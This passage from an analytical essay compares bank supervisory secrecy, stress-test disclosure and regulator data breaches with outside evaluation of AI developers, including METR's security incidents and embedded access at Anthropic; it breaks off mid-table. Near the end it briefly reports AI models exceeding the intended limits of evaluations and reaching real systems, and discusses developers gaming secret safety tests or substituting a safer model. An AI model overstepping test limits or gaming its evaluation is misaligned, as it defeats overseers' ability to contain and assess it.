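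The affair probably added to the demand for looser secrecy rules, but its influence is hard to separate from that of other complaints. Hill released the 175 further documents and was chairman when the FDIC proposed its new disclosure rules in June 2026. However, public arguments for reform have mostly concerned delay and expense. Bank Director's *FDIC Moves to Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules* reports that Hill and the head of the OCC both complained about the burden of handling routine permission requests, while Michelle Bowman argued that broad secrecy makes it harder to coordinate and share information about risks. Senator Bill Hagerty's request fits the crypto case better, because he wanted banks to be able to show CSI to members of Congress in confidence. This would have let a bank with a pause letter show it to its senator.

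### Research on capture

Two well-known cases are not enough to establish how often examiners are too lenient, or why. Economists have tried to measure this, but it is difficult because agencies supervise different banks, and one that gives better ratings may simply have healthier banks.

Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found a way around this problem in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014). Many state-chartered banks have a federal and a state supervisor who take turns examining them on a schedule fixed in advance, so the economists could compare the ratings each supervisor gave the same bank. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. Banks also reported worse loans and held more capital when a federal examiner was in charge. In states where the gap between federal and state ratings was larger,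 banks failed more often and were less likely to repay government aid.

This is good evidence that the same rules can produce different ratings depending on who applies them, but weaker evidence of capture. State supervisors seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources. The economists found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks.

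The study also cannot show that secrecy made anyone lenient, because the ratings were secret whichever agency gave them. It does show that secrecy can hide uneven supervision from depositors, who could not have known that their bank's rating depended partly on which agency's turn it was to examine it. The economists could measure the gap because they had access to the confidential ratings.

In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used a large collection of public résumés to test two theories about why examiners move to the industry. One is that examiners go easy on banks in return for jobs, in which case more of them should leave when enforcement is light. The other is that banks hire examiners for their knowledge of complicated rules, in which case demand for them should be highest when enforcement is strict. They found that more people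 left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, which fits the second theory better.

The result is reassuring, but it is about whole states and years, and the economists measured strictness by enforcement actions, which make up a tiny share of what supervisors ask of banks. An examiner who quietly dropped a finding and later joined the bank would not stand out in these data.

The GAO's *Large Bank Supervision: OCC Could Better Address Risk of Regulatory Capture* (2019) examined the OCC's safeguards against capture. It found that the OCC had relevant policies but identified weaknesses in how the agency documented its supervision and handled conflicts of interest. It did not establish that any examiner had been captured. Still, poor documentation matters more in a secret system. If nobody records why a finding changed between the draft and final versions, neither an auditor with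 full access nor a historian 25 years later can find out.

### Existing safeguards

The Fed rotates examiners under a five-year limit, which prevents very long relationships, but the supervisor Beim quoted thought capture had set in after three weeks. Rotation also means that a new team has to learn about the bank before it can challenge the bank's managers with confidence. The study of alternating examinations did not test the rotation of individuals, but it suggests that bringing in a different agency may help more than replacing one examiner with a colleague, since the second agency has its own bosses and habits.

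Federal law also bars a senior examiner from working for a bank for a year after she leaves government if she had lead responsibility for that bank for at least two months of her last year there. The Fed extended its restrictions to more staff in 2016. Such a cooling-off period can stop a bank from immediately rewarding an examiner with a job, but in the Goldman case the examiner went to a firm that advised the bank he had supervised. New York's regulator found that Goldman had let him work for this client despite a post-employment restriction. Goldman's own controls eventually exposed the leak. Longer bans might make evasion harder, but they could also discourage skilled people from becoming examiners.

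Reviews across several banks let examiners compare one bank with its peers and make it harder for a single team to lower its standards unnoticed. The April 2012 meeting about conflicts of interest served roughly this purpose. By Segarra's account it worked, because specialists with no attachment to Goldman agreed with her. But they could not ensure that the conclusion stood, and the leader of the Goldman team still pressed her to withdraw it. Such a review offers more protection if managers have to record their reasons for overruling it.

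Inspectors general can read confidential files and publish their conclusions. The FDIC's inspector general identified the main faults in the handling of the pause letters more than a year before the letters became public. That is the best evidence among these cases that an internal watchdog can work without full disclosure. But he reported five months after the FDIC had stopped sending the letters, and the agency he criticized influenced what the public could read. Inspectors general also tend to investigate after something has gone visibly wrong, as at SVB, so they may never notice a lenient examiner whose bank survives.

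The newest safeguard protects banks from excessive strictness. In August 2026 the FDIC opened an office to hear banks' appeals against supervisory findings (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC launches supervisory appeals panel*). A panel of three officials, who between them have worked in supervision and in banking, will decide the cases. The panel is too new to judge. It could help a bank that receives an unreasonable finding, though a bank that has waited a year for an answer may have no decision to appeal. No bank will appeal on the grounds that its examiners were too lenient, and the depositors and investors who might object to leniency never see the findings.

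## What happened when supervisors published

US supervisors published bank-by-bank results of a stress test during the panic of 2009, and Congress has required them to publish formal enforcement orders since 1989. The European Central Bank (ECB) has published part of its assessment of individual banks since 2020, and the Federal Reserve now plans to publish the models it uses in its stress tests. These cases offer a way to check the claim that disclosure causes runs and makes banks less candid.

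### Why disclosure might backfire

Edward Prescott, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, argued in a 2008 article that a supervisor who publishes what banks report will receive worse reports. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a bank's managers know that its loans are worse than they look. If they admit this in confidence, the supervisor makes the bank hold more capital, which costs it $50 million. If they hide it, the expected penalty is $200 million, so they admit it. But if the supervisor will publish the admission, nervous lenders will charge the bank an extra $300 million. Admitting the problem would then cost $350 million, so the managers do better to hide it. Publication could therefore leave both the supervisor and the public knowing less.

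The supervisor could double the penalty or inspect more loans itself. Prescott's argument is therefore stronger for information that only the managers have, such as their doubts about a new business, than for anything an examiner can work out from the loan files.

Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra surveyed other possible drawbacks of disclosure in a 2014 article on whether supervisors should publish stress-test results. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2015) group these drawbacks under three headings in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*. First, banks may stop insuring each other. If ten banks know that one of them will lose $10 billion, but not which, each would promise $1 billion to whichever bank is hit. If the supervisor names the bank before they sign, the other nine have no reason to promise anything. Second, investors may do less research of their own if they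 think the published results make it worthless. Third, managers may choose loans that do well in the test over loans that are good for the bank.

Goldstein and Sapra expected publication to damage mutual insurance among banks more in normal times than in a crisis, when banks have already mostly stopped lending to each other. If they were right, publishing in early 2009 did less of this damage than it would have in normal times.

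### The 2009 stress test

By then investors knew that US banks faced large losses on mortgages and other loans, but not how large the losses would be or which banks could survive them. In February the government announced that it would stress test the 19 largest bank holding companies, which held about two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system. A stress test estimates what would happen to a bank's capital in an imagined downturn. In the harsher of the two scenarios, the economy shrank by 3.3 percent in 2009 and did not grow in 2010, while house prices fell another 22 percent.

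More than 150 examiners and analysts worked on the test for ten weeks, according to *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, a speech by the Fed's chairman at the time (Bernanke, 2009). Each company first estimated its own losses and income over two years. Examiners questioned managers about these estimates, compared them with those of the other companies, and adjusted them using their own judgment and statistical models. They then calculated how much capital each company needed immediately to finish 2010 above two minimum ratios, even in the harsher scenario. Because they were examining 19 companies at once, they could spot an implausibly optimistic estimate by comparing it with the rest, so they depended less on any one bank's candor.

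On May 7 supervisors published each company's results. The 19 companies could lose about $600 billion over two years in the harsher scenario. This included losses on 9.1 percent of their loans, a higher rate than in the worst years of the 1930s. Based on their end-2008 figures, ten of the companies were short of capital by a total of $185 billion. Asset sales, other capital measures and better income than the test assumed had since covered $110 billion, which left $75 billion to cover. Bank of America needed $33.9 billion and PNC needed $0.6 billion.

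The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) explained that supervisors had departed from their usual secrecy to reduce uncertainty and restore confidence. Secrecy may protect a weak bank from a run in ordinary times, but in a panic it can also hurt strong banks, because investors who can't tell which banks are weak pull back from all of them. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2009), which monitored the bank rescue, called the release of information unprecedented. Even so, the supervisors published estimated losses and capital needs but not the banks' ratings or examination reports.

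The Treasury also promised to provide capital to any of the 19 banks that could not raise enough from private investors. SVB had no such promise when it announced a loss and a plan to raise capital in 2023.

Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, measured how investors reacted. For each of the 18 companies with traded shares, the economists estimated how its share price normally moved with an index of financial companies, using data from before the crisis. The "abnormal return" is the part of a price change that this relationship does not explain:

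abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × index return)

Here β measures how strongly the share normally responds to the index, and α is its average return when the index does not move. The economists added up the abnormal returns over three trading days around each of four events. These are the averages, in percent, weighted by the companies' market value:

| Event in 2009 | Companies short of capital | Other tested companies |
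|---|---|---|
| Government announces the test (February 9–11) | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| Government explains how it will use the results (February 23–25) | 16.8 | −0.1 |
| Fed publishes the method (April 23–27) | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Supervisors publish the results (May 6–8) | 10.1 | −2.2 |

Shares rose when supervisors revealed that a company was short of capital because investors had largely worked out which companies would fall short, and the total gap of $75 billion was smaller than the $100–200 billion analysts had expected. After allowing for the gap that investors expected at each company, the economists found that a larger published gap went with a lower return. Investors had learned from the supervisors how weak each company was. Morgan (2011), in *Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity*, concluded that banks are neither fully opaque nor fully transparent.

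When the results came out, the cost of insuring against default by the companies with a gap also fell, by 0.59 percentage points relative to the others. So the feared flight from banks that supervisors had publicly called weak did not happen. The ten companies, along with several that had no gap, then raised $100 billion in common equity, and only one of them, GMAC (now Ally Financial), needed the Treasury's capital.

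It is harder to say how much of this was due to the published numbers. The largest gain came in late February, before there were any results, when Bernanke indicated that the government would not use the test to nationalize banks and the Treasury set out the terms of its support. Peristiani and colleagues also measured the gap that investors expected only indirectly, by each company's gain on those days, and they had only 18 companies. The episode is good evidence that supervisors can safely publish bad news in a panic if they also guarantee the money to deal with it, but it provides little evidence about publishing the same news without a guarantee.

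### Annual tests in calmer years

The Fed kept testing large banks after the crisis, and from 2012 it published each bank's results every year. Flannery and colleagues studied nine announcements between 2009 and 2015. Averaging the share price changes, as earlier researchers had done, can hide a reaction. If one bank rises 3 percent on good news and another falls 3 percent on bad news, the average is zero even though investors learned something about both. The economists therefore also measured the size of each abnormal return, regardless of direction.

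The average abnormal movement was 2.0 percent around the eight announcements after 2009, compared with 1.3 percent in ordinary periods. Trading in the shares also rose, and riskier and more indebted banks reacted more. The published results thus still contained news, though less than in 2009. *Stress testing programs and credit risk opacity of banks*, which covers tests from 2009 to 2019, supports this conclusion, finding that credit rating agencies disagreed less about banks after the US results came out.

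Flannery and colleagues then looked for the costs that Goldstein and Sapra had described:

- **Private research.** The number of stock analysts following the average tested bank rose by six or seven, a larger increase than at other big banks. Their forecasts did not become less accurate.
- **Mutual insurance.** Tested banks did not reduce their short-term borrowing from other institutions compared with banks outside the tests, even when they had done badly.
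- **Choice of loans.** If the Fed predicted higher losses than a bank did on, say, credit cards, the bank might be expected to lend less on them. The economists found no consistent sign of this.

This is reassuring, but those were good years for banks, and few failed the test. The economists also had only totals for broad types of loan, so they could not see whether a bank had replaced safe mortgages with risky ones.

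The study also does not test Prescott's prediction, because its data do not include what managers chose not to tell the Fed. By then the Fed had found ways to rely less on managers. *Stress Testing Banks* (Bernanke 2013) reports that it was collecting detailed data on more than 350 million consumer loans and running over 40 models of its own. A supervisor that can calculate a bank's losses from its loan records risks less by publishing them than one that has to ask the managers.

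### Enforcement orders since 1989

In 1985 the FDIC proposed to publish its formal orders against banks. Only 57 of the 768 comment letters it received supported the idea. Banks warned of runs, and the proposal stalled. In August 1989, during a wave of savings and loan failures, Congress passed a law requiring federal bank regulators to publish their final orders.

This change makes it possible to compare secret supervision with public supervision, but the earlier orders were hard to obtain. *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2019) describes how the two economists asked the FDIC and the National Archives for them several times without success. When a regulator ended an old order after August 1989, however, it had to publish the termination, which named the bank and gave the date of the original order. The economists used these notices to reconstruct orders from the four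 years before the law, and later found some from 1983 and 1984 in the National Archives.

In the 2019 draft, publishing an order reduced a bank's deposits by 3 to 7 percent compared with secrecy, and uninsured deposits also fell substantially. The decline was larger where newspapers covered the order. The banks of 1985 were right that depositors would leave, but this loss is much smaller than a typical run. Most of the banks with published orders were small, and their depositors learned the news from a local paper. Large depositors at a bank like SVB could react much faster.

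*Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2021) found that regulators changed too, issuing more orders, acting sooner, and relying more on signs of trouble that the public could also see. Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny* gives figures from a later version of the study. Before the law, a bank with more bad loans than three-quarters of banks was 1.48 times as likely to receive an order as a bank with fewer bad loans than three-quarters of banks. Afterwards, it was 1.75 times as likely.

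The likely reason is that regulators did not want the public to catch them ignoring an obvious problem. This fits the charge that secrecy makes leniency easier. But publication also gives regulators a reason to neglect dangers that only they can see, which matters when a bank's official capital ratio looks healthy, as SVB's did. Regulators also seem to have written more defensively. The average order became 46 percent longer, contained more boilerplate and took an extra 5.5 years of education to understand.

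The savings and loan crisis would have led to more orders around 1989 even if they had stayed secret. The economists tested for this and for competition from savings institutions, and their results held up. Their most convincing evidence comes from comparing counties. If publicity changed regulators' behavior, the change should be largest where more people read newspapers, and it was. In counties with high newspaper circulation, regulators became 40 percent more likely to issue an order and acted 31 percent faster. A national crisis or a general increase in regulators' powers would not easily explain that pattern.

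The findings on bank failures are harder to interpret. Banks that received an order after the law were 36 to 45 percent more likely to fail than those that had received one in secret, and failed almost nine months sooner, even though their capital ratios improved. The economists attribute the additional and earlier failures to departing depositors. But they found secret orders through termination notices from after August 1989, which could exaggerate the difference. A bank that received an order in 1986 and failed in 1988 would have no such notice, so the sample of secret orders probably contains too many survivors. The orders from the National Archives reduce this problem but cover only two years.

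Even if publication does bring failures forward, closing a hopeless bank nine months earlier can save the deposit insurance fund money, because such a bank often keeps losing money while it stays open. But closing a bank that would have recovered is a waste, and the study does not establish how many banks were of each kind.

It also covers only formal orders. A supervisor who wants to avoid publicity can send a private letter instead, as the FDIC did with banks' crypto plans, and an economist counting orders would see only fewer orders. Brookings' *Why Is Bank Enforcement Declining* describes formal actions as one of the few parts of supervision that outsiders can track across the industry. Conversable Economist's *Is the Fed Taking It Too Easy on Bank Enforcement* (2026) reports that the Fed's actions fell sharply in 2020 and kept falling under both parties. Outsiders cannot tell whether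 this is because banks now behave better, supervisors have become more lenient, or both sides now settle more problems in private.

### Capital requirements in the euro area

The ECB publishes something closer to a current judgment on each bank. Every year it reviews the large banks it supervises and sets each one a "Pillar 2 requirement", a binding amount of capital on top of the legal minimum for all banks. Since January 2020 it has listed these requirements by bank on its website. It does not publish each bank's supervisory score, its detailed reasons, or its "Pillar 2 guidance", a further amount it expects the bank to hold but does not strictly require.

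If the ECB publishes a rise in a bank's requirement from 2 to 2.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets, investors learn that the ECB has become more worried about the bank. They do not learn whether the problem is bad loans or bad managers, or what anyone at the bank told the examiners.

The effect of publication is hard to measure. Many publicly traded banks had already announced their requirements, so the first list contained less news. Within weeks, the pandemic hit bank shares and the ECB temporarily relaxed its capital demands. Both would have obscured any small reaction to the list. None of these publications appears to have started a run, which is some evidence against the worst fears, though a capital requirement is a much milder signal than a failing rating.

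### Publishing the supervisor's own models

The Fed publishes banks' stress test results but has kept the models that produce them partly secret. In 2013, Bernanke acknowledged that bankers complained of a "black box" and gave two reasons for the secrecy. If banks knew the models, they could adopt them instead of maintaining their own, which would make the test easier to pass. And if every bank used the Fed's models, they would all miss the same risks, a danger he called a "model monoculture".

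A bank could game a published model. Suppose the Fed's mortgage model doesn't account for whether the lender checked the borrower's income, and predicts that 3 percent of the money lent will be lost in a recession either way. The actual loss would be 3 percent on checked loans and 6 percent on unchecked ones. A bank that moves $20 billion from checked to unchecked loans earns more, because unchecked loans pay more interest. Its predicted loss stays at $600 million, but its actual loss in a recession doubles to $1.2 billion. Similarly, a developer that knew the questions in a secret AI safety test could train its model to pass without making it safer.

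The finding that banks did not change their lending in response to the Fed's loss estimates is not very reassuring here, because those banks did not have the full models and the economists could not have seen a shift from one kind of mortgage to another.

The argument for publishing the models is based on their effect on capital requirements. Since 2020 the Fed has used the test to set each large bank's "stress capital buffer", which depends mainly on how far the bank's capital ratio falls in the harsh scenario. For a bank with $400 billion in risk-weighted assets, a model that predicts a fall of 4 percentage points instead of 3 can add $4 billion to required capital. US agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and consider comments before they impose it. Banks argue that the secret models are effectively rules, and that secrecy prevents them from finding and challenging errors.

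Banking and business groups sued the Fed in December 2024, objecting that its opaque models made capital requirements volatile and sometimes unjustified (Hintze, 2026). Bowman regretted that the Board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

On October 24, 2025, the Fed issued two proposals, which Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) summarize. In the first, it asked for comments on its models and on a permanent process for consulting the public about the scenarios each year and about any material change to the models. In the second, it asked for comments on the 2026 scenarios. The published documents would generally include each model's equations, variables and coefficients, according to a Federal Reserve staff memo (2025). With those, a bank could estimate its own result quite closely.

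The due process argument is strong, and publication could also improve the models. The Fed has long told banks that people who did not build a model should criticize it. Its own models had internal checkers and a council of outside experts, but thousands of bank analysts and academics would probably find errors that those reviewers missed. But Bernanke's worry remains. The Fed can stop banks from rearranging their balance sheets for a particular scenario by testing the positions they held before the scenario was released. That would not help with a blind spot that stays in the model year after year. The Fed would need to revise the model quickly to fix it, and a duty to consult on every material change would slow that down.

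The Fed extended the comment period to February 21, 2026 (*Supervisory Stress Test Methodology*, 2026). On February 4 it adopted the 2026 scenarios largely as proposed, but voted to keep banks' existing buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that took the comments into account (Federal Reserve, 2026). Banks therefore ended 2026 with their old requirements, but knew far more about how the Fed would calculate the next ones. If any of them use that knowledge to take on more loans whose risks the models underestimate, the public may not find out until a recession.

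## When the supervisor's own systems are breached

Outsiders have learned supervisory secrets when officials published them voluntarily, when a judge ordered their disclosure, and when an insider leaked them. Intruders can also steal them. A supervisor stores many banks' secrets together, which makes it an attractive target.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten banks has a 2 percent chance of a serious breach in any year, independently of the others. If their supervisor keeps copies of all their secrets on an equally secure system, each bank's chance of exposure almost doubles, to 3.96 percent. The chance that all ten are exposed in the same year rises from almost zero to about 2 percent. US banks have experienced something like this simultaneous exposure.

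### The OCC's email

Intruders had access to email at the OCC for about 21 months, from May 2023 until February 2025. They could read roughly 150,000 messages in the mailboxes of about 103 officials, according to a draft letter to Congress and two people familiar with the matter, cited in *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators’ emails for over a year* (Murphy and Bleiberg, 2025). The officials included senior deputy comptrollers and international banking supervisors. The OCC learned of the intrusion from Microsoft, which hosted the email, on February 11, 2025, and cut off the access the next day.

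The OCC (2025) first disclosed the breach publicly on February 26, reporting that it affected a "limited number" of accounts and that there was no sign of any effect on the financial sector. On April 8 it told Congress that the breach was a major incident and that the emails included highly sensitive information on banks' financial condition. In the OCC announcement, acting Comptroller Rodney Hood blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" and promised accountability for any internal warnings that staff had missed, the same kind of lapse that OCC examiners criticize in banks.

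It is less clear what the intruders read. *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, besides financial data, the material banks send the OCC includes assessments of their vulnerabilities to hackers and even the contents of National Security Letters, which can name the targets of secret terrorism and espionage investigations. The vulnerability assessments would help an attacker far more than a bank's supervisory rating would. In mid-April the OCC had not yet told banks whether the intruders had obtained information about their cyber defenses.

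JPMorgan Chase and BNY stopped sending the OCC information electronically. Bank of America did too, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Banking Dive. Citigroup continued. Robertson and colleagues note that an enforcement order had put it under closer OCC supervision, while Banking Dive's source said that Citigroup did not usually email classified information anyway. Examiners stationed inside the banks kept their access, so a former OCC enforcement lawyer went too far in calling the banks' refusal a "fundamental breakdown" of the agency's power to examine. But the episode shows a limit to exchanging secrecy for access, since a legal duty of confidentiality does little to reassure a bank if the supervisor cannot secure its own email. Another former OCC lawyer, quoted by Sagalow (2025), didn't think the banks were "crazy" to hold back, since they owe confidentiality to others.

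The banks were also angry about how they found out, as some learned the extent of the breach from the press in April. A bank must report a serious computer incident to its regulator within 36 hours, but a federal agency that loses a bank's information has had to notify the bank only as quickly as practicable and without unreasonable delay. Four financial trade groups complained about this difference to the Treasury secretary in SIFMA's *Data Security Reforms for Federal Financial Regulators (Joint Trades)* (2025). They asked the agencies to notify banks within 72 hours, let banks keep their most sensitive data on their own systems, and delete the copies the agencies already held.

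The trade groups also objected to how much examiners collect. They reported an average of 100 requests for information before an examination and another 75 to 100 during it, a quarter of which repeated other agencies' requests. Banks have an interest in giving examiners less, but collecting less would also leave less for intruders to steal.

### What the agencies promised in July 2026

The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC responded on July 16, 2026, with their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach*. It concerns "highly sensitive information" and gives four examples: diagrams of a bank's computer networks, detailed results of tests in which hired experts try to break in, technical details of security weaknesses, and plans for replacing senior managers. The list is open-ended, so a bank could ask for the same treatment for a proprietary model.

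The bank tells its examiners which of the requested documents it considers highly sensitive. The examiners discuss this with the bank's managers, then decide whether they agree and how to protect the material. They may read it at the bank, view it on the bank's systems, or accept a redacted or summarized version. If they later decide they need the information for their records, they can obtain it with their superiors' approval. A bank that disagrees can raise the matter with more senior officials at the agency.

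Examiners will therefore consider reading data without copying it, but banks have no right to insist on this. BPI, which represents large banks, welcomed the agencies' statement for making clear that banks "can maintain control" of highly sensitive data in their own systems, but the statement does not guarantee that. The agencies also did not promise to delete the copies they already hold.

The promise about breaches has a similar catch. In the Federal Reserve's press release, *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026), the agencies promise to notify affected banks of a material breach within 72 hours of discovering it. Under the statement itself, the 72 hours begin only once the agency has a reasonable basis to believe that a compromise has occurred *and* has determined which banks it affects. The OCC confirmed its intrusion on February 12, 2025,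 so under the press release it would have had to tell the banks by about February 15. Under the statement, the clock might not have started for two months, because the OCC was still reviewing the emails' contents when it wrote to bank chief executives on April 14. The agencies also promise to give notice "as soon as practicable", but that is close to the vague standard the banks had complained about.

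Neither promise is enforceable, because the agencies specify in the statement that it creates no legal rights against them. Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, contrasts this with the banks' 36-hour deadline, which is in a binding rule.

Later events suggest the danger has not passed. In September the Fed's inspector general reported weaknesses in how the central bank identifies and resolves security incidents (Volkova, 2026, *Fed watchdog flags gaps in security incident oversight*). In November someone broke into some of the systems at FinCEN, the Treasury bureau to which banks report suspicious transactions. Investigators have found no evidence that the intruder reached its main databases (Greig, 2026, *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*). On December 1 the heads of the banking agencies assured a House committee that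 they were being vigilant. The OCC had recently hired a new chief of information security (Bracken, 2026, *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*).

### Two near misses at an AI evaluator

An outside evaluator of AI developers faces the same problem. Anthropic let METR work inside the company in 2026, and that spring METR also had access to the most capable internal models at Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Someone who broke into METR's systems might therefore find secrets of four competing companies.

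In August METR (2026) described two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March attackers stole a METR key, a kind of password that lets software send queries to an AI model running on an AI developer's computers. The key worked only for models that were already public. The attackers used it for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 in credits that the developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice, partly because its normal testing uses so much computing that the extra traffic did not stand out. Once it noticed, it canceled the key and alerted the developer.

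In May METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, possibly to access frontier models. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left some unpublished test data open to anyone who found a particular flaw. The database was supposed to cover only non-sensitive models, but it also contained some output from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. The attackers had probed the same part of the system, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or obtained any private data.

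METR sorts its data into four levels of sensitivity. The top level covers developers' trade secrets and business information, such as how they design and train their models, when they plan to release them, and what has gone wrong internally. The next level covers results and outputs from private models, and the keys for accessing those models. METR believes the attackers accessed no data in either level.

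METR reached that conclusion in its own investigation, conducted with a security firm it employs. It showed its account to several of the AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes in response. An inspector general can check a similar claim by the Fed or the FDIC, but METR doesn't have one. Still, METR volunteered far more detail about two near misses than the OCC did in its first notice about a real breach. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones.

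### Taking copies or reading on the premises

An overseer can copy a company's documents and study them on its own systems, or leave them with the company and read them there. Trade groups strongly prefer the second arrangement. SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026) recommends that examiners view most sensitive material at the bank, by screen-sharing, or through bank-run software that records what they open and restricts copying. The recommendation covers AI models, the data behind them, and validation records.

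This is clearly safer for the documents. If the OCC's officials had read banks' security reports on the banks' own screens, intruders in their email might have found only notes and conclusions. Those can be sensitive too, and an examiner's login to a bank's systems is worth stealing. Unlike a stolen file, though, a stolen login can be canceled, as METR canceled its key.

Reading files at the bank makes the examiner less independent. Suppose she suspects that the bank's assumptions about its deposits are too optimistic, and opens the file on them three days in a row. The treasurer can see this in the bank's log and prepare his colleagues before she interviews them, so she learns much less by comparing their answers. Reading at the bank also brings examiners back into the offices that the New York Fed had been moving them out of.

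Supervisors can hardly do some of their work without copies of bank records. The Fed can't run its stress-test models on millions of loan records if it can only view them on a screen in a bank's office. Copies also preserve evidence. The Fed could reconstruct its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank because the supervisors had kept records, and an inspector general would struggle to review an examination if only the bank had a key document.

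Banks could also use security as an excuse to show examiners less. Some already decline to hand over certain files, according to SIFMA. The trade groups argue that detailed break-in test results should not leave the bank, and that the damage leaked succession plans could do outweighs any examiner's need to see them. SIFMA's companion article, *For Examiner Eyes Only*, describes granular details as often "extraneous" to the examiners' job. Sometimes they are, but the fault in SVB's interest-rate model lay in detailed assumptions about how long deposits would stay, which a summary prepared by the bank could easily have left out.

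Whether the supervisor should copy material or only read it at the bank depends on how the examiner needs to use it. She can read a network diagram at the bank, judge whether the defenses are adequate, and keep only her conclusion. Loan records are useful mainly in bulk, so the supervisor needs copies, but these can often omit the borrowers' names.

If a document stays with the company, the overseer can keep a digital fingerprint of it, which is a short code calculated from the file. Any change to the file would produce a different code, so an investigator could check years later whether the file the company produces is the one the examiner read. Someone who stole the fingerprint would learn practically nothing about a long document. The fingerprint is no help if the company has deleted the document, so the overseer would also need a rule requiring the company to keep it.

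### Why model weights raise the stakes

Stolen model weights are harder to contain than a stolen loan file. A borrower may suffer badly if her file is stolen, but the bank can warn her, and the information about her finances gradually goes out of date. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission and retrain it to remove the safeguards against misuse. The developer can block a customer who misuses its service, but it cannot switch off a stolen copy. If the model can help someone carry out cyberattacks, the people at risk include many who have never dealt with the developer.

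Private weights do not appear in any of METR's four categories, which suggests that METR does not normally hold them. Evaluators can do much of their work by querying a model on the developer's computers. They need deeper access to study a model's internal workings, or to retrain it to find out what it could do without safeguards, but the developer can provide that access on its own machines too.

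Working on the developer's premises also weakens the evaluator's independence, because the developer could see the test questions and game later tests. The developer could promise not to record the queries, but the evaluator would have to trust that promise. It could also supply a safer model than the one its staff use. Comparing fingerprints of the two sets of weights would expose the switch, but only if the evaluator can be sure which files the developer's machines are running. To be sure, the evaluator needs its own people at the developer, with authority to inspect the machines. METR has worked on a developer's premises at least once, when it spent six days at OpenAI investigating a security incident, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

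Unlike a loan file, a model can also take actions while someone is testing it. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of tests at two outside organizations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company's models reached real computer systems because an outside evaluator's test environment was misconfigured. An overseer that runs a powerful model on its own systems therefore has to contain the model as well as keep intruders out.

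## METR inside Anthropic in 2026: deep access under a private contract

Evaluators who work at an AI developer, on its machines, do not have to store its secrets or contain its models themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), committed the company to admitting such evaluators. He argued that AI developers should slow down enough for safety work to keep up, and he wanted outsiders to confirm that they do. Under his plan, each frontier AI developer would give a team of embedded evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access much like an employee's. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how the company trains its models and how the finished models behave. Anthropic would do this without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei asked governments to require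 them to do the same.

He cited banking as a precedent because it "sometimes involves regulatory 'supervisors' embedded along with employees". "Sometimes" is accurate, because only the largest banks have year-round teams, and by 2014 the New York Fed was moving its teams out of the banks' offices. METR's arrangement resembles bank supervision mostly in placing outsiders among employees. METR entered Anthropic by invitation, whereas bank examiners enter under a statute and cannot be refused. But METR has more freedom to publish. It can release its conclusions about Anthropic, except for what the company makes it remove, while examiners may not normally reveal their conclusions about a named bank.

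### The October terms

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive this access. The company's reasons resembled the usual ones for bank secrecy. It wants to account publicly for its decisions, but some of the evidence would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive, so it shows the evidence to evaluators and lets them report their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consulting firm Accenture.

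Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

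Anthropic does not appear to pay METR cash for this work. METR took no payment for the assessment it published in November, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyze data. Model access is valuable enough to steal, and attackers took one of METR's keys in March. But METR does not need free access to pay its staff, because donations fund it. METR's *Updates* page records about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026.

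METR decides what to publish about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto publication. Anthropic does have a contractual right to redact non-public information before publication. Under the October terms, this right covers only narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and details of how Anthropic designs its models. METR may publicly describe and criticize the redactions, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

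The category for legal advice protects less than it seems to. Anthropic lacks the exception that lets banks show privileged papers to their supervisors without waiving privilege, so it might lose the privilege as soon as METR read a lawyer's memo. That risk gives it a reason to withhold such papers altogether.

The arrangement differs from bank supervision in several ways:

| | Team at a large US bank | METR at Anthropic |
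|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Examination statutes | Anthropic's own commitment |
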